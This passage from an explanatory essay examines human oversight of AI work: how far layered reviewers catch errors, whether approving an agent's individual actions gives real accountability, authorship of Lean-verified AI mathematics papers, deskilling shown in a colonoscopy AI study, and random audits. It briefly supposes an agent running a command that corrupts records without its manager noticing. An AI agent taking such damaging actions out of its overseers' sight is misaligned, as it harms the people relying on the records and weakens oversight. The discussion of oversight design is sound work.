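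If two reviewers each wrongly confirm 10 per cent of false matches, and they err independently, both will confirm only 1 per cent of false matches. If each recognises 90 per cent of true matches, both will confirm only 81 per cent of them. In practice, the reviewers will probably share some mistakes, because they look at the same blurred photograph after the same software has suggested a name.

### Accountability and skill

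One objection to coarse oversight is that it lets people avoid responsibility. A manager who judged only the finished repair can truthfully say that nobody showed them the command that corrupted the records. Approving every action would leave a fuller record, but 30 clicks are poor evidence that the manager understood any of the actions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that listing and summarising an agent's actions, the usual way of keeping people informed, creates "an illusion of accountability". Someone who signed a specification can at least answer a specific question, such as why it left out customers on annual plans.

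That reply works only if a named person signs. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that OpenAI listed itself as the author of all 722 of its papers, which is highly unusual in mathematics. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

Friedman also argues that believing a result because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority, and that he doesn't know it is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. For an engineer who needs the theorem, Lean's acceptance is enough, and it is a better reason to believe the result than a single referee's approval. A mathematician who wants to use the ideas in a proof still has to understand it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that explains the new ideas behind the Riemann proof.

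The objection about skill is harder to answer. People learn to judge whole pieces of work partly by handling the details, so reviewers who never read code may write poor specifications for it. A Polish study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) gives some evidence of this loss of skill. After four clinics introduced AI that pointed out growths during colonoscopies, doctors working without it found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent before. The study compared two periods without assigning doctors at random, so differences between patients or workloads could explain some of the fall.

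Random audits could partly meet this objection. An engineer who works through one randomly chosen repair a week, reading every action and every changed line, keeps in practice while producing the data the company needs. The engineer should do the audit without AI help, and ideally before seeing the automated verdict. It is unclear how much practice would be enough, or whether audits could teach a beginner what experienced reviewers learned by doing the work themselves.
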